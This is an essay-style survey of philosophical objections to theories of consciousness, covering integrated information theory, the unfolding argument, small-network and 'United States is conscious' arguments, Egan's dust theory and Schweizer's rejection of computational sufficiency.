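In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Scott Aaronson argues that the theory attributes enormous amounts of consciousness to very simple machines. He describes a system that holds a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies it by a fixed matrix. He chose a matrix for which every large part of the new list depends heavily on every large part of the old one. DVD players use similar mathematics to correct errors. Under the version of Φ he used, the system's score is half the information it contains. He says that a system with about 10^14 numbers would score higher than any plausible value for a human brain.

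Aaronson argues that logic gates with only a few connections each can also integrate information well. He is answering the possible objection that a real machine would carry out the multiplication through such gates and might therefore score poorly. He gives the example of an expander graph, which can be built with three wires per gate. In this network, every group of gates on one side connects to a larger group on the other, up to the size of the network.

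Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that the network doesn't have to be an expander. He said that a plain square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson estimates that the score of a grid with n gates grows like the square root of n, while the score of a single row stays about the same however long the row gets. This is because dividing a square grid of a million gates down the middle cuts about a thousand connections, while dividing a row cuts only the connection between two neighbours.

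Tononi tried to make this seem less strange by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. Even in this seemingly empty experience, we are aware of many locations, and of which are near each other and which are to the left or right. He argued that a grid's causal relations have the same structure. Aaronson objected that our experience of looking at a wall isn't evidence that a wall is conscious. He added that we also experience an ordered series of locations when we look at a rope, yet according to the theory, a row of gates has no comparable experience.

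Aaronson's better objection is about the evidence for the theory. Tononi counts it in the theory's favour that the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons but is poorly integrated, seems to contribute little to consciousness, since people who lose it remain conscious. But this shows only that the cerebellum isn't part of the consciousness they report. It might have a separate one. Aaronson argues that if we can dismiss that possibility as implausible, we can dismiss the conscious grid in the same way. I think he is right that Tononi can't rely on our ordinary judgements about the cerebellum and then reject them about the grid.

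In a newer reply, Barrett and colleagues accept that Φ grows without limit as an inactive grid gets larger, but deny that a high Φ means a great deal of consciousness in every respect. An inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would never change. Its content would be an empty space, with no sense of time passing. Besides Φ, they propose measuring how much the contents of experience vary over time and how complex their structure is. By those measures, the grid would have a minimal form of consciousness, whatever its size.

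This reply works best for a grid that does nothing. Aaronson had pointed out that his matrix system can run repeatedly, using each result as the next input. A grid of XOR gates can do the same, and its states would then keep changing. Barrett and colleagues could still say that the regular wiring limits how complex the experience is, but not that nothing happens in it. They also concede that it may be a problem, or at least counterintuitive, for even an inactive grid to have *some* consciousness.

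### Who chooses the units?

Albantakis and colleagues define physical existence by what a conscious observer could find by observing and manipulating things. Unlike Lerchner's mapmaker, this observer only tests the system. What a gate would do if someone set its neighbour to 1 is the same whether or not anyone sets it. Albantakis and colleagues weight all states equally for a similar reason, so that neither the system's actual history nor an observer's sample of it affects the score.

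The theory also has an answer to Ma and Kanai's question about grain. Under the theory, we compare every description of a brain, whether by its neurons or its molecules, and keep the one with the highest score, so we don't have to choose the grain ourselves. But this works only if every description has a score.

Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory's formulas give no result in many cases, a problem that Barrett and Pedro Mediano had raised in 2019. The formulas need the probability of the next state given only the present one, and some descriptions of a system don't supply it. For example, Turing's wheel turns from position 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. If we call position 1 "low" and the other two "high", a high wheel stays high if it has just come from low and otherwise goes low, so the present state alone doesn't determine the next one. In the usual descriptions of brains, the next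 state also depends on earlier states, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculation gives no result for a brain.

A defender could give positions 2 and 3 equal weight, which makes the probability of going low one half. This assumes a complete underlying description with a finite number of states. Tononi and colleagues do assume that the world ultimately consists of discrete units in discrete states. Barrett and colleagues note that the most successful theories in physics use continuous fields, and that no equal weighting exists for a continuous quantity without fixed limits. If a physicist has to set the limits, the score may depend on which limits they choose.

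So far, researchers have applied the full calculation only to small idealised networks. In patients, they use other measures. One successful method stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and records the response through electrodes on the scalp. The response is varied and widespread in people who are awake, but local and uniform under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. Barrett and colleagues call this measure a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because Φ has no defined value to compare it with. They add that other theories can explain the same results.

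Even if every description had a score, someone would have to specify which descriptions to compare. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit to be more integrated than any of its parts, which rules out treating a random scattering of atoms as one unit. It is less clear what rules out grouping a unit's conditions into states in an odd way, as Putnam did. An outsider couldn't choose such a grouping at will, because the theory selects the description with the highest score. But a contrived grouping might have the highest score, and the theory would then attribute a contrived experience to the system.

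Ties between ways of dividing a system cause a different difficulty. Aaronson found that in his first example every division was equally good under the earlier rules, so Φ had no definite value. To get one, he had to change the matrix so that it integrated *less* information. The current version has rules for ties, but the score can depend on them. The recurrent pair scores 2 ibits only because the rule selects the tied cut with the largest loss, and it would score 1 if the rule selected the smallest. Albantakis and colleagues justify their rule by the principle that what exists is whatever exists the most, though they also hold that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

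The theory gives strange results for the three lamps. Lamp A copies B, B copies C, and C lights if exactly one of A and B was lit. If we consider only single lamps and one-second steps, the whole set scores 2 ibits. So does the pair B and C, because with A held fixed, B copies C while C either copies or reverses B. When overlapping sets tie for the highest score, Albantakis and colleagues exclude all of them and choose the next best set that doesn't tie with an overlapping one. No other set of lamps scores above zero, so perfectly reliable lamps would have no experience. If each lamp made a mistake once in a hundred steps, the whole set would score about 1.91 ibits and the pair about 1.93, so B and C would be conscious and A would not.

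An observer doesn't decide any of this, since the rules are the same for everyone. But the five features of experience that the theory starts from don't seem to require these particular rules. Two people could accept all five, resolve ties differently and disagree about which lamps are conscious. The theory still avoids observer-relativity to the extent that an outsider's interpretation makes no difference, but it doesn't yet give the single answer that exclusion was supposed to guarantee.

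### Unfolding a brain

Aaronson objected that the theory finds consciousness in simple machines. Critics also object that it denies consciousness to machines that could behave exactly as we do. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) noted that a network with feedback can have a functional equivalent without feedback, which has a Φ of zero.

The method replaces time with space. To reproduce three steps of the recurrent pair, we build four layers of two units each and set the first layer to the pair's starting state. Each unit then copies the opposite unit in the layer before, so the second layer shows the pair's state after one step, the third its state after two, and the fourth its state after three. Signals only travel forward, so the network scores zero. If the original system takes inputs, we deliver each one to the appropriate layer. Reproducing an hour of brain activity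 in one-millisecond steps would take 3.6 million copies of the brain's neurons, so nobody is going to build such a network, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues developed this into the unfolding argument. Experiments on consciousness depend on what people say or do, such as reporting that they saw a flash or pressing a button. An unfolded brain would give the same reports and press the same buttons. If those reports are good evidence of experience, the theory is wrong to say that the unfolded brain has none. If they aren't, it is hard to see what evidence could support the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that integrated information theory, and any other theory that makes consciousness depend on causal structure in this way, is either false or outside science.

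Albantakis and colleagues accept the construction and use it themselves to illustrate the theory. They hold that consciousness is "about being, not doing", so a conscious system and an unconscious one can behave in the same way. Other defenders say that we should begin with our own experience and not with reports. They argue that each of us knows directly that we are conscious, and can look for the theory that best explains this before applying that theory to anything else. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2021 that first-person experience can't rescue the theory. People can be certain of their own experience without knowing which features of their brain it depends on.

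However, it seems too strong to call the theory untestable. Human brains have feedback, and we have good reason to trust what most people say about their experiences. Albantakis and colleagues predict that a part of the cortex that is inactive but still able to fire can contribute to experience, while a part that has been made unable to fire can't. Reports of no difference between the two would count against the theory. But if the prediction held, a functionalist could also explain it, by saying that inactivating the cells changes the brain's organisation. Experiments on people could therefore refute the theory, but they couldn't show that an unfolded brain lacks experience.

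The argument also threatens many versions of functionalism. *No Substitute for Functionalism* and *Falsification and consciousness*, both from 2020, disagree about how widely the problem applies. The first defends a kind of functionalism that treats a computer and a universal machine simulating it as functionally the same. Because such a theory depends only on the function a system performs, it implies the same thing about a brain and its unfolded copy, so swapping one for the other can't count against it.

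Chalmers's functionalism doesn't have this protection, because it takes account of internal organisation. The unfolded brain's components and their rules differ from the original's, so on his definition it may not implement the same combinatorial-state automaton. He can add a requirement that makes the two equivalent, but he would have to ensure it doesn't also let in the paper strips and notebooks. If he instead denies that the unfolded brain is conscious, he too has to answer Doerig and colleagues, because its reports would be just like ours.

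## Does attributing consciousness too widely refute a theory?

When Aaronson argued that integrated information theory implies that a large grid of logic gates is conscious, Tononi accepted the result and kept the theory. A computational functionalist could try to do the same with Putnam's rock. But that would mean accepting far more, since the rock would have every experience and the grid would have only one.

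### Empty theories and over-permissive ones

A theory that is merely over-permissive still separates conscious systems from the rest, though it counts some surprising things as conscious. Integrated information theory, for example, implies that a big enough grid is conscious and that a network whose signals travel in only one direction is not. It could be wrong about both. Computational functionalism combined with the simple mapping account is empty, because it doesn't distinguish between any systems or states. It implies that a rock has every experience, and that a patient has a toothache both before and after the dentist's injection, because the patient's brain runs every computation at both times. Nothing a dentist or a neuroscientist could discover would count for or against it. Even people who are happy to say that rocks have minds, and so could accept an over-permissive theory, would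 have no use for an empty one.

Curtis-Trudel splits the triviality argument into two steps. The first goes from an account of implementation to the claim that every system implements every computation, and the second goes from that claim to the conclusion that physical computation is trivial. Several of the weaker results about mappings don't show that every system implements every computation. The strip of paper, the dial and the theorem about alignment maps make functionalism only partly empty, because the theory can still distinguish systems that behave differently, though not systems that behave alike but work differently inside. The circuit with four voltage ranges doesn't make functionalism empty at all, since the theory would give that circuit two minds where we expected one and give most circuits none. The fact that every object implements *some* computation supports neither charge.

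### Seven neurons

Neuroscientists have also charged theories of consciousness with being too permissive, without relying on contrived mappings. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that a handful of neurons can meet the central condition of each leading theory.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
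| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable "resonant" state | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and one that controls vigilance |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat, with one neuron as the sensor and one as the switch |

Adding a further requirement, such as attention, ability or size, doesn't obviously help. A network can have attention if it receives one extra input from a second small group of neurons. A pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, but presumably experiences nothing. And if three neurons in a row aren't conscious, it is hard to see why ten billion in a row would be.

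Complexity looks more promising. In 1998 Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that favours tightly connected clusters with a large repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues satisfy it with nine neurons in three loosely linked clusters. Each neuron's state is a string of bits, and the three neurons in a cluster agree on a string by majority vote. The vote on the first bit takes 100 milliseconds and each later vote takes half as long as the one before, so the neurons can agree on any number of bits within 200 milliseconds. With ten bits, a cluster has 1,024 states to choose from. Real neurons couldn't vote this fast, since the tenth vote would take about 0.2 milliseconds, less than a single pulse usually lasts. But transistors could, and the measure doesn't require neurons.

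Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, examine global workspace theory in the same way. According to the theory, groups of neurons compete for access to a workspace, and the winner's information is broadcast. This explains some experiments well. If an experimenter flashes an arrow and quickly follows it with another shape, people only sometimes see the arrow, and activity spreads further through the cortex when they do. But two peripheral neurons and a small central group are enough for a workspace. Suppose one peripheral neuron responds to light and the other to sound, and each inhibits the other. The more active one suppresses the other and drives the central neurons, which keep one another active and send the result back out. Defenders of the theory don't usually call such a network conscious, so they need a further condition to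 exclude it. They may also need one to exclude the immune system, which arguably broadcasts information too.

The small network argument is one of four tests that Doerig and colleagues set. A theory should also explain cases like the flashed arrow, where the same stimulus is sometimes consciously perceived and sometimes not. It should have an answer to the unfolding argument and identify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues apply the tests to 13 theories and find a difficulty for every one, though they don't think that alone is a reason to discard a theory.

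Theories often avoid attributing consciousness too widely only by leaving it unclear which systems are conscious. On some higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious because of a thought about it. If "thought" has its everyday meaning, these theories don't specify which animals or machines have thoughts. If it is defined more loosely, even a two-stage computer program would count as conscious.

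### Theories about brains

Many of these theories may not be about two-neuron networks. Herzog and colleagues mention in a footnote that Stephen Grossberg, who proposed that all conscious states are resonant states, stressed that he was not yet asserting that all resonant states are conscious. Charging the battery can make the difference between a car that starts and one that doesn't, but only if the rest of the car is in place. Similarly, broadcasting might make the difference between seeing and not seeing the arrow in an awake human brain, with the rest of the brain as a necessary background.

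Herzog and colleagues agree that recurrence and complexity could be parts of a sufficient condition, and want to know what the other parts are. That is a fair request, but a theory can be a good theory of human vision without identifying them. A computational functionalist can't give this reply, because the sufficiency thesis covers anything that runs the right computation. A functionalist who says that broadcasting is that computation has to accept that the tiny workspace is conscious.

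One could also ask how anybody knows that two neurons feel nothing. Herzog and colleagues offer little argument beyond saying that one wouldn't want to call such networks conscious, and they report that Victor Lamme, a leading advocate of recurrent processing, accepts that they have an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. Nobody can question the network to find out. But the evidence for these theories comes from brains with billions of neurons, and applying them to a pair is an enormous extrapolation. If the result seems absurd, we have more reason to distrust the extrapolation than to reject the theory's account of brains.

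Lamme's position also leaves unclear how many minds there are when networks merge. If we connect two conscious networks of three neurons each, there might be one mind, still two, or a new one for every loop in the combined wiring. Herzog and colleagues see no obvious reason why more conscious parts should produce the single consciousness we seem to have.

### Rabbits, supersquids and the United States

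Philosophers call these opposite mistakes liberalism and chauvinism, terms that Ned Block introduced in 1978. A theory is liberal if it attributes minds to things that don't have them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that do. Block illustrated liberalism with the population of China. If each person in China played the part of one neuron and they communicated in the right pattern, the nation could briefly have the functional organisation of a brain. Block thought it absurd that the nation would then have experiences. A theory can avoid this result by requiring real neurons, but it then implies that an alien without neurons couldn't feel pain, however intelligently it behaved.

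Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that an actual country already raises this problem. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and he thinks they should also accept that some very odd aliens would be. His "supersquids" think with nodes in a thousand detachable tentacles, which roam the sea and communicate by light signals. His "antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but have ten million insects in place of neurons. Accepting both as conscious means accepting that a conscious being can be scattered in space and can be made of smaller creatures. The United States has both features, and he argues that it is at least as sophisticated as a rabbit.

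He supports this with arithmetic. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, so counting one eye per person gives 3 × 10^16 cells. Most of what Americans look at is the work of other Americans. If we count one three-hundredth of this stimulation as communication between people, we get 10^14 again. The country also pursues goals and monitors itself. Its army steers around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its parts, and its State Department announces its opinions.

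Fred Dretske objected, in correspondence, that the United States' representations are conventional because they depend on people's conscious states, whereas a conscious being needs natural ones. Schwitzgebel agrees that calling a column of mercury a thermometer doesn't make it conscious. But he points out that the citizens are parts of the United States, not outside users who assign meanings to it. So his case, though strange, doesn't make consciousness observer-relative.

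Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mostly from individual people's abilities and not from how they interact. An anthead controlled by two intelligent homunculi who talk to each other might lack a mind of its own for the same reason. Schwitzgebel replies that rabbits and humans may also do most of their cognitive work in subsystems that then share their results, as global workspace theory suggests.

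A computational functionalist can also reply that a system may have as many connections as a brain, and pursue goals as a brain does, without running the computation that a brain runs. If consciousness requires a quite specific computation, nobody has shown that the United States performs it. But the same is true of rabbits and the hypothetical antheads, so the more narrowly functionalists specify the computation, the more likely they are to be chauvinists.

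### Rejecting the theory or adding to it

*New Paper in Draft* (2012), Schwitzgebel's blog post announcing the argument, left four responses open: accept that the country is conscious, reject materialism, find a good reason to exclude the country, or distrust this style of metaphysics.

Rejecting every theory with a strange consequence would leave us with very few. Schwitzgebel thinks any theory specific enough to settle which things on Earth are conscious will have some bizarre implication. For example, if consciousness requires language, dogs and babies feel nothing. A strange consequence is then a problem to weigh against the problems of rival theories, and can't refute a theory by itself.

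Adding a condition to the theory is more popular. While still a functionalist, Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can feel pain separately, to exclude swarms of bees. Block answered with a story in which tiny conscious organisms take over the jobs of your neurons. You would behave as before and still insist that you were conscious, but on Putnam's condition you would feel nothing. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory. If a country held a large enough election with enough questions on the ballot, the electorate might integrate more information than any voter's brain. Under the postulate, one more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness without anybody noticing.

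Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends another way to exclude the country. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that Kammerer's principle may not exclude every actual group, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its individual members, and that it seems ad hoc. Doerig and colleagues worry more generally that if a theory correctly separates conscious from unconscious systems only after somebody adds a condition, the condition may explain more than the theory did.

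### If every rock is in pain

Accepting an over-permissive theory can have large ethical consequences, but we could still make ethical judgments, because our actions would still affect which experiences occur. If two connected neurons have a faint experience, cutting the connection ends it, and we can ask how much that matters. Schwitzgebel raises the difficult questions of whether Exxon-Mobil would also be conscious if the United States were, and whether it would have rights.

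The science fiction writer Greg Egan explored something closer to Putnam's result in his 1994 novel *Permutation City*. In the novel's dust theory, the successive states of a mind can be scattered anywhere in space and time, in any order, and the experience will still happen. Every possible observer is therefore somewhere in the "dust". In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers, Egan says that the roboticist Hans Moravec's essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* deals with essentially the same ideas. A natural objection is that scattered states don't cause one another. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causation is nothing more than correlations between states. Chalmers's strong conditionals imply that causation involves more than that, since they concern what would have happened if the states had been different.

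Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously himself, because the world is too orderly. An observer needs some order to have lasting experiences, but doesn't need the same physical laws to hold everywhere. If every arrangement that contains an observer is real, Egan estimates that those with chaotic surroundings outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. We should therefore expect to see chaos, and we don't. Observers' need for order can't explain this, because the world is more orderly than they need it to be. A participant in *getting over dust theory*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that lawful simulations may contain a higher density of observers. This might solve the problem, but a defender of the theory would have to explain where the higher density comes from if every arrangement is equally real.

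The same difficulty affects predictions. If you put a kettle on the stove, the dust contains a continuation of you who sees it boil and others who see it vanish, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to boil. The theory also undermines its own evidence. We believe a rock's physical state never recurs because we trust physics, and we trust physics because we remember or have read about experiments. But if Egan's estimate is right, most observers with exactly those memories live in chaotic surroundings where nobody did the experiments.

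The consequences for ethics are just as bad. If every rock already hosts every pain, nothing anyone does can change the total amount of suffering or pleasure. Giving a patient an anaesthetic wouldn't change what the rocks feel. It wouldn't end the patient's pain either, because some mapping would still match the anaesthetised brain to the computation for pain. Destroying a rock wouldn't help, since the rubble and dust would run the same computations.

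Egan's readers have asked why the characters in the novel care about their goals if every outcome happens to some version of them. He answers that some people would become passive and others would carry on. That is probably true, but it isn't a reason to carry on. He also regrets treating the evolution of intelligent life inside a computer uncritically, because it would involve billions of creatures suffering and dying. That regret makes sense only if running the program adds suffering, and on the pure dust theory the suffering exists whether or not anyone runs it.

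Being unable to interact with a mind doesn't show that it doesn't suffer. The paralysed patient on the operating table can't interact with anyone. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion dismisses the dust theory because nobody can interact with a mind whose states are scattered across space and time. Helping the people we can interact with and ignoring the rest is sensible practical advice, but if the patient's brain runs every computation, it doesn't tell us which of the patient's experiences to care about.

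Weighting interpretations by their simplicity would restore most of what we lose by accepting that every rock is in pain, because an anaesthetic would again reduce the weighted total of pain. Similar weights might give us a reason to expect a kettle to boil. But then the weights, rather than the claim that every rock is in pain, would determine what we should do and expect.

### Giving up sufficiency

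Schweizer would give up the sufficiency thesis instead. In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, he imagines that cognitive scientists discover the program behind human thought. If a critic points out that a bucket of water implements it too, he thinks they can answer "Yes, and so what?", because the bucket does nothing that needs a cognitive explanation. Nobody thinks such mappings threaten electrical engineering, either.

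He thinks the restrictions that other philosophers build into the definition of implementation belong instead in particular scientific explanations. To explain a vending machine as an automaton, we require the inputs to be real coins, the outputs to be real cans, and the automaton's steps to match the mechanism between them. To explain a person, we require real speech and action, and steps that match what neuroscientists find in the brain. These requirements exclude the bucket from the explanation, though it still counts as an implementation. They also let a scientist predict both a person's next words and the next state of their brain, so the explanation isn't empty.

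This works for a science of cognition, which has behaviour to explain. Its use for a theory of experience is less clear. In an earlier paper, *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?* (2012), Schweizer imagines a robot that discusses sunsets and complains when someone stirs Marmite into its wine. He thinks the robot might still have no experiences, because it could do all this by processing information. He argues that experiences are actual events, and that a program is an abstraction and can't produce anything. If a brain and a machine share only a program, they have no physical feature in common that could produce the same experience in both. He concludes that experience depends on intrinsic physical properties of the brain.

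A functionalist can answer that two systems running the same program in Chalmers's sense share something physical, namely their pattern of causes. Schweizer can't easily accept this, because on his liberal account of implementation, two systems can run the same program without sharing a pattern of causes. So part of his case against sufficiency depends on that account, which he wants to keep.

Schweizer's two papers are also in tension. In the later one he denies that being a mind is an intrinsic property of certain arrangements of matter, but in the earlier one he says that conscious states depend on intrinsic properties of the brain. The papers are consistent if being a mind is a matter of abilities, which come in degrees, and experience is something else. But then giving up sufficiency preserves the computational theory of cognition while abandoning computational functionalism about consciousness.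 Schweizer allows that other physical systems might share the properties that make brains conscious, but he doesn't identify those properties. Until somebody does, we can't use his view to determine whether a supersquid feels pain.
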